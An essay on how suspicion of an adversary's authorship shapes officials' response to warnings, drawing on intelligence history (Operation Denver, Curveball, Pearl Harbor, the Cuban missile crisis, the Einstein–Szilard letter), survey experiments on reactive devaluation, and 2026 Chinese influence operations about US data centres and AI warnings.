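The best-known cases are a biased sample. Stalin's mistake in 1941 is famous because of what followed, but few people write about a planted report that a desk officer correctly threw away. To find out how often suspicion misleads officials, a historian would also need to know how many false warnings they rejected, how many false ones they believed, and how many true ones they acted on. Nobody has those numbers. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, wrote that American intelligence estimates had correctly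 predicted what foreign governments would do in "hundreds of cases". But he didn't list them, and he was defending the CIA office he led, which drafted the estimates, after a notorious error.

A handful of cases can show what the other outcomes look like and how easily a failure with another cause could be mistaken for misplaced suspicion, but they can't supply the missing numbers either.

### A warning that the KGB did plant

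In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB used as an outlet, printed a letter headed "AIDS May Invade India". Its anonymous author, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the US military had created the disease in experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland and was doing similar work in neighbouring Pakistan. The letter had little effect, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), and the KGB waited two years before trying again.

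Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* publishes a telegram from the relaunch, dated 7 September 1985, in which the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help convince people abroad that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments "that spun out of control". The KGB cited reports in the Indian press that it had probably planted itself. The next month a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, printed the story. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, joined the campaign under the code name "Denver". In 1986 someone at a summit in Zimbabwe handed out a brochure containing a study by Jakob Segal, a biologist in East Berlin, and his wife Lilli, who argued that the virus was artificial.

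Operation Denver, an AIDS disinformation campaign, worked better than the KGB and the Stasi had expected, according to History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. Its story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries by the time Bailey (1987), a State Department official, described the Soviet role to American newspaper readers in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation*. Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part in 1992.

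Here the charge of authorship was correct, and the telegram is the kind of evidence needed to support it. But the KGB didn't invent everything. Other rumours of an American government role in AIDS were already circulating in 1983, and the KGB apparently took some of its material from sensational Western reports. Segal always said he had started his research on his own initiative. A Stasi officer told the Bulgarians that his service had drawn Segal to the subject, but most of the files that might settle the question disappeared in 1989 and 1990. Segal, the best-known scientist in the operation, may therefore have believed what he wrote.

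The story was false because HIV descends from a virus of African apes and was infecting people decades before anyone could engineer a virus. Proof of the KGB's role gave readers a good reason to ignore the anonymous letter, whose only support was its author's supposed standing. Segal's argument was signed and technical, so other scientists could test it, and they had to test it to know it was wrong.

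### An informant whom analysts wanted to believe

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts made the opposite mistake and accepted a false warning. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but largely kept American officers away from him.

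In the late 1990s, American analysts wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment, they wrote that it did. Their claim that Iraq had mobile factories for making these weapons relied mainly on a source known as Curveball, who had made the story up. The *Case Study* of Iraq in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush, examines how this happened. The Commission concluded overall, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war ..." about Iraqi weapons.

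The Commission found, in passages OnTheIssues reproduces, that the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service had not even tried to validate Curveball's reporting. It also found that signs of trouble had emerged well before the October estimate, but analysts resisted them because they were "unduly wedded to a source that supported their assumptions". The early signs suggested instability more than dishonesty, but the Commission still thought analysts should have become more sceptical and told their readers so.

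These analysts expected Saddam Hussein's government to hide its weapons, and they tended to explain missing evidence as successful concealment. Yet they too readily believed Curveball, an Iraqi who accused that government. Stalin, too, had accepted the reports that fitted his expectations and rejected the rest. Telling the analysts or Stalin to be more suspicious in general would not have helped much, but a serious attempt to check Curveball's account might well have exposed him.

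The Iraqi informant known as Curveball later said that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. No enemy had planted him, so an officer checking his reports would have learned more by asking about his own motives than by looking for a hostile state behind them.

The Commission's explanation may be incomplete. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the Commission had not established whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard, and that nobody could judge its recommendations without knowing this. If White House pressure was a major cause, better vetting would have fixed only part of the problem.

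### Pearl Harbor and the trouble with signals

American officials failed to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, but they did not suspect that anyone was deceiving them. Some of their best information came from Japanese diplomatic messages decoded by American codebreakers, and they trusted it. Wohlstetter wrote that the United States had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. A review in the CIA's journal highlights her qualification that "no single person or agency" ever had all the signals at once.

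History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her argument that signals pointing elsewhere were only part of the difficulty in foreseeing the attack on Pearl Harbor. Earlier alarms had also come to nothing, and American planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning. After Washington warned in late November that war was possible, the Army's commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and had aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of planes, and the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from California.

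In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lay more in "a poverty of expectations" than in a lack of skill at reading signals.

The historian David Kahn objected in 1991 that the failure was in collection, because the Americans had no message announcing an attack on Pearl Harbor. The closest thing they had was a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in the harbour, which the Americans took for ordinary espionage. If Kahn is right, better analysis would probably not have been enough. Wohlstetter could reply that analysts might have connected this request with other clues, but that is much easier to do afterwards.

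Another objection is that no message is inherently a signal. Analysts sort messages using hypotheses, and according to the biographical page *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)*, a later book on CIA failures argues that these hypotheses come from the culture and identity of the analysts' unit. This seems to correct Wohlstetter more than refute her, since she also stressed expectations. It does mean that removing noise would not be enough if nobody in the unit could imagine the event. Whaley's objection, that a deceiver may supply a clear false explanation, is stronger in Stalin's case than in this one.

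An analyst can also fail to deliver a warning that she half believes. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a problem of timing, in which an analyst must either alert a leader now or wait for better evidence. Her choice depends partly on what she thinks the leader wants. To an outsider, an agency that is waiting, or has lost a report among many others, may look like one that has dismissed the report as propaganda.

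### The missiles that analysts did not expect in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet arms shipments to Cuba increased sharply. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. They accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought installing them would be incompatible with Soviet practice. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. The introduction to CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in the agencies' history.

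Kent argued in his defence that his analysts had very little evidence. The CIA's Inspector General later found eight reports from observers on the ground, among a thousand or more, that might relate to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have made anyone stop and think, and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved these observers wrong. Many of them were refugees who wanted the United States to remove Castro, which was another reason for caution. Kent had considered a worst-case estimate, but he shared Grabo's worry about losing credibility and also feared that frightened readers would choose a disastrous policy.

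Critics accused the analysts of failing to see the world as Soviet leaders did. Kent was annoyed at being told something so basic to his job, but his own account supports the criticism. He wrote of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," and Khrushchev's mistake was about how Americans would react. According to Heitchue (2022), the analysts concluded that the Soviets would have foreseen American outrage. They had assumed that Khrushchev understood the American mood as well as they did. Kent speculated that the Soviets had seen American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos as signs of weakness.

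Kent also argued that events had partly vindicated the analysts, since Khrushchev withdrew the missiles once he saw the American reaction. The analysts had judged that reaction correctly, but their job was to predict what Khrushchev would do. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) concludes that being aware of mental traps is not enough to avoid them. Kent knew the traps well and described several in his own article.

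John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had disagreed with his own analysts. From August he argued that the Soviets would not send so many anti-aircraft missiles just to defend Castro, and that they probably meant to keep spy planes away from something more valuable. He cabled his doubts to Washington from his honeymoon in France while the analysts were finishing the estimate, but they didn't change their conclusion. McCone had the same evidence of the build-up as the analysts and interpreted it differently.

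Nobody suspected McCone of working for an enemy, yet he failed to persuade his own staff. This suggests that AI researchers might not convince an agency even if it trusted them. After McCone returned, he pressed for flights over western Cuba, and the photographs settled the question in his favor.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In 1939 two refugee physicists at Columbia University, Leo Szilard from Hungary and Enrico Fermi from Italy, were studying whether splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb, records that a colleague arranged for Fermi to meet Navy representatives in March. The Navy asked the scientists to keep it informed. Szilard heard that one of the Navy's advisers had also asked whether Fermi was a Fascist.

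Szilard then drafted a letter for Einstein, a more famous refugee, to sign. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August, Einstein (1939) wrote that uranium might soon become an important source of energy. He warned that it might also make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany might already be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, presented the letter on 11 October. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe, while Szilard recalled that Sachs had been slow to deliver it. Neither explanation involves distrust of the scientists.

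Roosevelt quickly set up a Uranium Committee. At its first meeting, an Army officer told the scientists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, replied that in that case perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. The committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, but the money took months to arrive. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

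Distrust of foreigners then added to the delay. In 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi, because Congress might investigate if the government spent heavily on the advice of non-citizens and the project failed. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers 2002) describes an Army intelligence investigation of the two men that August. The Army's report called Szilard, a Jew who had fled Hitler, very pro-German, and advised against employing either man on secret work. On 1 November Einstein vouched for Szilard in an FBI interview, calling him "absolutely honest, reliable, and trustworthy", according to the record reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Leo Szilard*. The same day, Columbia put Szilard on its payroll under a $40,000 government contract.

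American officials committed fully only after British scientists had reached a more definite result. According to *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014), the Uranium Committee thought by early 1941 that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. A British committee known as MAUD concluded that building one would be much easier than the Americans believed, and the physicist Mark Oliphant went to the United States to make sure they understood. Vannevar Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes an American review that November, which estimated that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt sent his approval in January 1942, when the country was at war.

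Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference to when the Americans built the bomb, while the Nuclear Museum calls it "vital". The letter did bring the first government money, but the Uranium Committee failed to persuade the leading scientific administrators that a bomb was worth building, so Wellerstein has the better case about the full programme. The warning was also wrong on one important point, because Germany never came close to having a bomb.

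Officials never stopped suspecting Szilard. In 1943 General Groves ordered that the investigation of him continue "despite the barreness of the results". But officials could still use his physics, because other scientists had confirmed it. It also helped that he was asking for a weapon. In 1945 Szilard tried to warn Roosevelt about the long-term danger of using the bomb, but the President died before they could meet. Szilard also served on a committee of project scientists that recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area before any attack on Japan, but the government's advisers rejected the idea. By then the government had spent a fortune and the scientists disagreed, so the contrast with 1939 is only weak evidence that officials listen more readily to calls for a weapon than to calls for restraint.

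### The cases by truth and response

The table counts the American tip about St Petersburg in 2017 as a separate case from the Crocus City Hall warning.

| Case | Was the warning true? | Response | Part played by suspicion of an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German invasion, 1941 | Yes | Stalin rejected it | Large |
| Tolkachev's offer to the CIA, 1977 | Yes, a genuine offer | The CIA refused contact for fourteen months, then accepted | Large, until he gave better evidence |
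| Crocus City Hall, 2024 | Yes | Putin denounced it; security services took some precautions | Unclear |
| St Petersburg, 2017 | Yes | Russia acted on it | None known |
| Bohr on an arms race, 1944 | Yes | Churchill and Roosevelt rejected it | Secondary; Churchill had already refused trusted colleagues |
| Pauling on fallout, 1958 | Broadly, though his figures were uncertain | Senators investigated him; governments banned most tests | Little effect on policy |
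| CFCs and ozone, 1974 | Yes | Governments restricted the gases | None known in government |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Yes, but scattered | Officials did not recognise it | None known |
| McCone on Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Analysts disagreed; photographs proved him right | None |
| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939 | Yes about the bomb, no about German progress | Officials acted slowly, then fully | Some delay; officials suspected the scientists more than the claim |
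| Soviet war scare, 1983 | Disputed | Analysts called it propaganda; Reagan took it more seriously | Large, and possibly correct |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Still uncertain in scale | Agencies were sceptical; the government funded research | Limited; amplification was real |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Unknowable | The two governments never adopted it | Secondary to strategic objections |
| AIDS and Fort Detrick, 1983–87 | No | American officials exposed it | Large, and correct |
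| Curveball, 2000–03 | No | Analysts believed it | None; they trusted him too much |

In two of these fifteen cases, the German invasion and Tolkachev's offer, officials fairly clearly rejected something true because they suspected an enemy was behind it. These cases show that the mistake happens, and that it doesn't require a dictator. They also show how it happens, as when Stalin used one imagined plot to explain away many separate reports.

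The table can't show how likely the mistake is. The fifteen cases were chosen rather than drawn at random, and a different fifteen could easily give another proportion. Even in a random sample, two in fifteen would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. To measure the effect of an enemy's name on its own, a researcher would also need cases where the same warning came from different senders and nothing else changed, which rarely happens.

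## Experiments on messages that seem to come from an adversary

Experimenters can show several groups of people the same message but name a different sender to each group. In 1986 Constance Stillinger and several other psychologists asked pedestrians in California about a nuclear disarmament plan that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had announced that January. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons and eliminate the rest over about fifteen years. The researchers told some people the plan was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Reagan's, and the rest that it came from a group of strategy analysts.

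Lee Ross (1995) reported in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* that 90 per cent of people judged the plan even-handed or good for the United States when they thought it was Reagan's, compared with 80 per cent when they thought it was the analysts' and 44 per cent when they thought it was Gorbachev's. Attributing the plan to an adversary instead of a neutral author therefore lowered the share by 36 percentage points, while attributing it to the country's own president raised it by only 10. Ross uses the term "reactive devaluation" for this tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it.

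Some of the drop is reasonable. A pedestrian who knows little about missiles can guess that Gorbachev wouldn't propose something that hurt his own country, and may conclude that the proposal would hurt the United States. The survey can't separate that inference from dislike, and the full study remained an unpublished manuscript. Respondents also judged whether a proposal was fair, not whether a claim was true. Gorbachev chose the terms of his plan, so his interests were evidence about them. China's interests are much weaker evidence about whether an American AI system can escape control, because nobody in Beijing chooses that.

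### Opponents who wrote a proposal and opponents who only liked it

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found the same pattern in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when they believed Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

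The second study also showed that people can treat their own government as the opponent. Jewish "hawks", unlike Jewish "doves", thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. An American official who distrusts an American AI company might react to its warnings in the same way, even with no foreign country involved.

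These experiments varied who wrote the proposal. Ifat Maoz's *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* tested something closer to the charge that a message benefits the adversary. Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had offered. Those who read that the Palestinians had accepted it thought less of the concession than those who read that they had rejected it, even though both groups knew that the offer came from Israel.

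An endorsement had a similar effect in Colombia, where the government was negotiating with the FARC guerrillas. Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz, in *Could Colombia's Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, describe a 2015 survey in which 1,390 people in the areas hit hardest by the war were asked about a proposal to give those areas more seats in the lower house of Congress. Support was 44.4 per cent when the proposal was presented simply as part of the peace process, and 31 per cent when respondents were also told that the FARC endorsed it. Explaining a policy more fully may not help much. In a later preregistered experiment on how political leaders influenced opinion about the peace deal, Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock found that additional information about its policies had little effect.

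None of these experiments exactly repeats the 1986 survey. Their results point in the same direction, but they can't confirm that an adversary's name usually lowers support by 36 points, and the Colombian effect was less than half that size. The tendency also has exceptions. In an experiment on climate treaties, learning that China would sign one made American adults more willing for the United States to sign it too, but didn't change American students' minds. China's signature makes a climate treaty more useful to everyone else, so a rival's approval can count in a proposal's favour when the problem is shared.

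Distrust can also make a message backfire. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, ran large survey experiments in India, South Africa and two other countries on accusations that a state had broken international law. The accusations persuaded some people and produced a backlash in others, depending on what they already believed and how far they trusted the source. A backlash is reasonable only if the accuser is more likely to make the accusation when it is false than when it is true.

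### The name of China in front of American officials

These surveys sampled the public, but *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested people much closer to government. Its 1,249 participants were current and former US officials in trade, development and national security, along with think tank experts and scholars of international relations. Each read about a research proposal to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science. The proposal had passed peer review, and the work was unclassified and exempt from export controls. The descriptions differed only in the field of research and in whether the foreign partners worked in Germany or China. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 7,154 scientists in the United States.

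| Response | Policy community, Germany | Policy community, China | Scientists, Germany | Scientists, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it | 68.2% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Fund it with conditions | 29.6% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Don't fund it | 2.3% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

The gap of about 40 points in unconditional support is very large for a one-word change. It hardly varied between fields, though it was somewhat smaller among the international relations scholars than among the officials and think-tank experts. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China reacted much like those who hadn't, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the gap.

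But the participants mostly responded to China by asking for safeguards, such as a guarantee that the partners had no military ties. Only about one in eight in the policy community refused outright. An agency that reacted this way to a suspect warning would rightly demand more evidence and keep investigating.

Officials may not treat a warning like a grant application. A partner in China might pass on technology however good the science was, so nationality bears more directly on a funding decision than on whether a claim is true. Germany is also a close ally, so part of the gap may come from respondents favouring Germany rather than marking down China. Only about 4.5 per cent of the scientists invited completed the survey, although the researchers weighted the answers to make them more representative.

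### Investigators who expect lies

Security officers also differ from the public because their work teaches them to look for deception. In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed videos of men denying a crime to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario and to 40 students, half of whom had received training in interrogation. Each video had four guilty suspects and four innocent ones. The investigators were no better than the students at telling them apart, but were more confident. People with more training and experience were also more likely to decide that a suspect was lying.

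The suspects were volunteers who had committed mock crimes, so they had much less to lose than real suspects. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) summarise an earlier experiment with the same interviews, which compared untrained observers with others who had learned a standard police technique for spotting lies. The trained observers were less accurate and more confident.

Kassin and colleagues then had students and investigators judge confessions by prison inmates, half of them true and half invented for the study. This time the investigators leaned towards believing the confessions, including false ones. Telling them that half were false removed this bias but did not make them more accurate. Together, the two results suggest that police tend to presume guilt rather than distrust everyone, so they are inclined to disbelieve denials and believe confessions.

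An intelligence officer with a similar habit would readily believe a source who confirmed an expected threat, as American analysts believed Curveball. The effect on an AI warning would depend on what the officer already believed about the sender. An officer who already suspected a researcher of being a foreign agent would hear the researcher's insistence on being independent as a suspect's denial.

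Some evidence comes from intelligence services themselves. In 1991 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan published a test of 509 people, including polygraph examiners from the CIA and other federal agencies, who watched videos of nurses lying or telling the truth about their feelings. Only the Secret Service group detected the lies better than chance. In 2014 Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave intelligence agents and college students a series of risky choices, describing the same outcomes sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident. That experiment did not test deception, but it gives reason to doubt that experience in intelligence protects people from ordinary errors of judgement.

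The police findings probably apply best to quick judgements about a person. They apply less well to a vetting officer with a file, who can check a source's story against other reports rather than rely on the source's manner. Expecting lies may also be justified in some jobs, as it may have been for CIA officers in Moscow who had to watch for KGB dangles.

### What a label does to a true message

Social media companies have labeled state-run outlets such as Russia's RT, and researchers have tested how people respond when they learn that a message has a foreign source. In 2020 Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people an RT video containing misinformation about an American election. A label identifying RT's connection to the Russian government could reduce the video's influence, but only when it was prominent enough for viewers to notice. The next year Jason Arnold, Alexandra Reckendorf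 and Amanda Wintersieck found that alerts identifying the hidden foreign source of a post made people less likely to believe and share it.

Those results are good news if the content is false, but they don't show whether readers check a labeled message or simply trust it less. If they simply trust it less, a true warning will lose credibility too. Experiments on labels for AI-written text come closer to answering this, although the labeled source is a machine rather than an adversary. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that labeling a headline AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false.

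A source label seems to weaken a full argument less than it weakens a headline. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The AI label made no significant difference to how far readers changed their minds, even though nearly all of them believed it. Readers can weigh an argument for themselves, but a headline gives them little to judge except its source. By the same logic, a foreign label should weaken a bare prediction of catastrophe more than a warning that gives its reasons. But readers may be less willing to separate an argument from its author when the author is a hostile government rather than an AI model.

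A warning about motives can also make people harder to persuade in general. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot tried to change people's opinions over at least three exchanges. Some participants first read a general warning about it, and in one study another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The intervention helped people resist, but resistance is a poor measure of judgement because someone who discounts every chatbot equally will also discount one that is right.

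### When a politician calls a true report fake

An official can call a warning an influence operation without any evidence. The "liar's dividend" is what public figures gain by falsely dismissing a true report as misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about, or watched on video, a real embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. They then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In one version, the politician suggested that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician accused opponents of spreading the story, which is closer to calling a warning a foreign plot.

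Both responses worked against written reports. In pooled results from four of the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with staying silent, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.) In the first experiment, the share of people opposed to the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician.

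The tactic mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain, when the politician attacked opponents just after the November 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues caution that the responses were not quite parallel, since the politician called the video a deepfake but only denied the written story. Fake video has also become much easier to make since then, so the tactic may now work better against real video.

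Claiming misinformation produced more support than apologising did, but its advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. It had no measurable effect on trust in the media compared with silence. In most of the experiments, it didn't clearly reduce belief in the story either, though on a more precise question in the last one, the share who believed that the politician had made the remark fell from 44 per cent to about 35. So people can support a politician who calls a report fake without being convinced that it is false.

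Applied to AI, this suggests that an official who calls a warning foreign propaganda might gain politically whether or not anyone believes the charge. But the experiments concerned politicians defending themselves against scandal, and a warning about AI needn't accuse any official. The comparison with a plain denial also makes it doubtful that a charge of foreign influence would achieve much more than simply disagreeing with the warning. Schiff and colleagues also studied voters rather than government analysts. A false charge could help a minister with the public while analysts in the minister's own agencies continued to examine the evidence.

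### Experiments on AI risk messages

No published experiment appears to have tested how officials or intelligence analysts respond to the same warning of AI catastrophe under an American name and a Chinese one. No one seems to have run that test on the public either. Researchers have mostly varied the content of messages about AI, not the sender.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on different themes with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied whether articles used human-like language for AI systems, with a separate "Doomsday" set of articles about severe risks. An experiment on AI's environmental impact did vary the messenger, but only between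 a scientist and a journalist.

*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report on focus groups by the consultancy Engagious, describes a plan to start from people's present worries about AI and then lead up to catastrophic risk. The consultants had not expected to need a real example of harm, but found that one made a real difference to whether participants thought catastrophe was plausible. Their example, an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, also led participants to talk about *The Terminator* and *2001*. Focus groups can't measure the size of an effect, but these suggest that a warning may sound like fiction to people before they think about who sent it.

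People who choose to hear the arguments about AI risk at length can end up very worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI was 70 per cent. The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are hardly typical.

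Polls have touched on the charge that stricter AI rules would benefit a rival. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that the public also cares about that lead. So voters can accept that a rival might gain from a policy and still want it. But a poll that mentions China to every respondent can't measure how much the mention reduces support.

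Officials may be less receptive to warnings than voters. In a survey across several countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that elite respondents were less likely than others to put safety before innovation. If security officials share that view, they may also be quicker to suspect an adversary behind a warning. Direct evidence about security officials is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public or AI experts, and its respondents worked in local government.

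The missing experiment could be small. Researchers could give officials the same technical warning, vary whether a Chinese agency wrote it, repeated it or stood to gain from it, and ask whether they would act, look further or drop it. If the effect matched the 40-point gap that Furnas and colleagues found, about 20 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect the size of the Colombian one would take about 200 in each group, and that many intelligence analysts would be hard to recruit.

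### From a survey to an agency

Working in government probably doesn't make people immune to these effects. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. The study of American policymakers and China supports the same conclusion.

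Survey experiments may not show how an agency would respond, because a survey respondent reads one message and answers within minutes, while an analyst can ask for the source's record, send questions back and change the assessment a month later. These advantages help only if somebody uses them, and the CIA had all of them when it ignored Tolkachev for fourteen months. Time can also make a first impression harder to change, because an officer who has written "probable provocation" in a file has a reason to defend that judgment.

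Rules can try to keep the sender separate from the message. Many Western services grade a report twice, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. In principle, an analyst could mark a claim from a hostile source as unreliable but confirmed. US Army researchers found in the 1960s and 1970s that the two grades tended to move together in practice, so a rule of this kind reduces the problem less than its designers intended. (Trials of other analytic techniques, and of devil's advocacy, bear on whether agencies can do better.)

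The US government also evaluated the disarmament plan from the 1986 survey. According to the National Security Archive, senior Soviet officials drafted the plan. Gorbachev saw it as a way to revive stalled talks and thought Reagan might accept it, since Reagan had often spoken of a world without nuclear weapons. Many American officials called it propaganda, as the pedestrians' answers would suggest, even though the officials had far more time and information than the pedestrians. But the administration debated the plan internally, and Reagan supported its goal. Those at the top considered the plan largely because the president already agreed with it.

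## How AI warnings have been received in Washington

In 2026, American politicians had real evidence that people in China were running covert influence operations about AI. The operations were about data centres, mainly their effect on electricity bills, and hardly mentioned catastrophe. Several politicians and commentators nevertheless extended their suspicion of data centre opponents to people who warn that AI could kill everyone.

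### What the Chinese accounts did

OpenAI thought the people behind the data-centre accounts it banned in June probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed online as Americans. In one case they asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a regional newspaper's story on rising prices at a grid operator's auctions. Accounts that were probably fake posted this kind of material on X beside links to genuine news. The second cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

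OpenAI found no meaningful spread from the first cluster. It put the second in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six grades for how far an influence operation spreads, and most of the posts it identified from that cluster drew little or no response. OpenAI depends on data centres, so any bias it had was probably towards making the threat look bigger, which makes its finding of almost no impact easier to believe.

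About three months later, X announced its own investigation. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, the company had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and about 200 of them (0.1%) had posted on AI and energy policy. X implied that it had removed the accounts but did not say so explicitly.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta points out that X also didn't disclose how many people engaged with the 200 accounts, or what the other 199,800 were doing. Darren Linvill, who tracks influence campaigns at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. DiResta, who used to study such networks at Stanford, warns against treating effort as impact. In 2022 her team analysed six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the American midterm elections. The networks produced 705,864 tweets,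 and 84 per cent of them got no likes.

Openly state-run media also covered data centres. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counts roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets between January and June, or about four a day across all three countries. About 46 Chinese state media articles, fewer than two a week, contrasted China's success in building computing capacity with American failure. Alethea sells risk monitoring to companies that might worry about such coverage, but it still concluded that foreign states had found existing opposition to data centres rather than created it.

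### The case for a larger campaign

People who think Beijing is behind the opposition can point to money rather than fake accounts with no readers, arguing that it matters more than posts and is harder to trace. Owen (2026) makes this case in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* China subsidises data centres at home and would gain from any delay in the United States. Owen, a former analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a May report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute on groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American in Shanghai with extensive ties to the Chinese Communist Party. If the Chinese government substantially supports such groups, their work could count as foreign malign influence under American law. The operation OpenAI caught may also have been unusually clumsy. Linvill himself said he couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying people to oppose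 data centres.

Republicans in Congress took up the argument in June. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the director of the FBI and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead the President's council of science advisers. According to Gizmodo, they cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI development. They asked for a briefing by 18 June.

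On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party". His letter carries more weight than most because he chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee (The Washington Times, 2026) and sent a copy to the director of the CIA. Cotton (2026) accepted that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs, but wrote that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had reportedly put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups.

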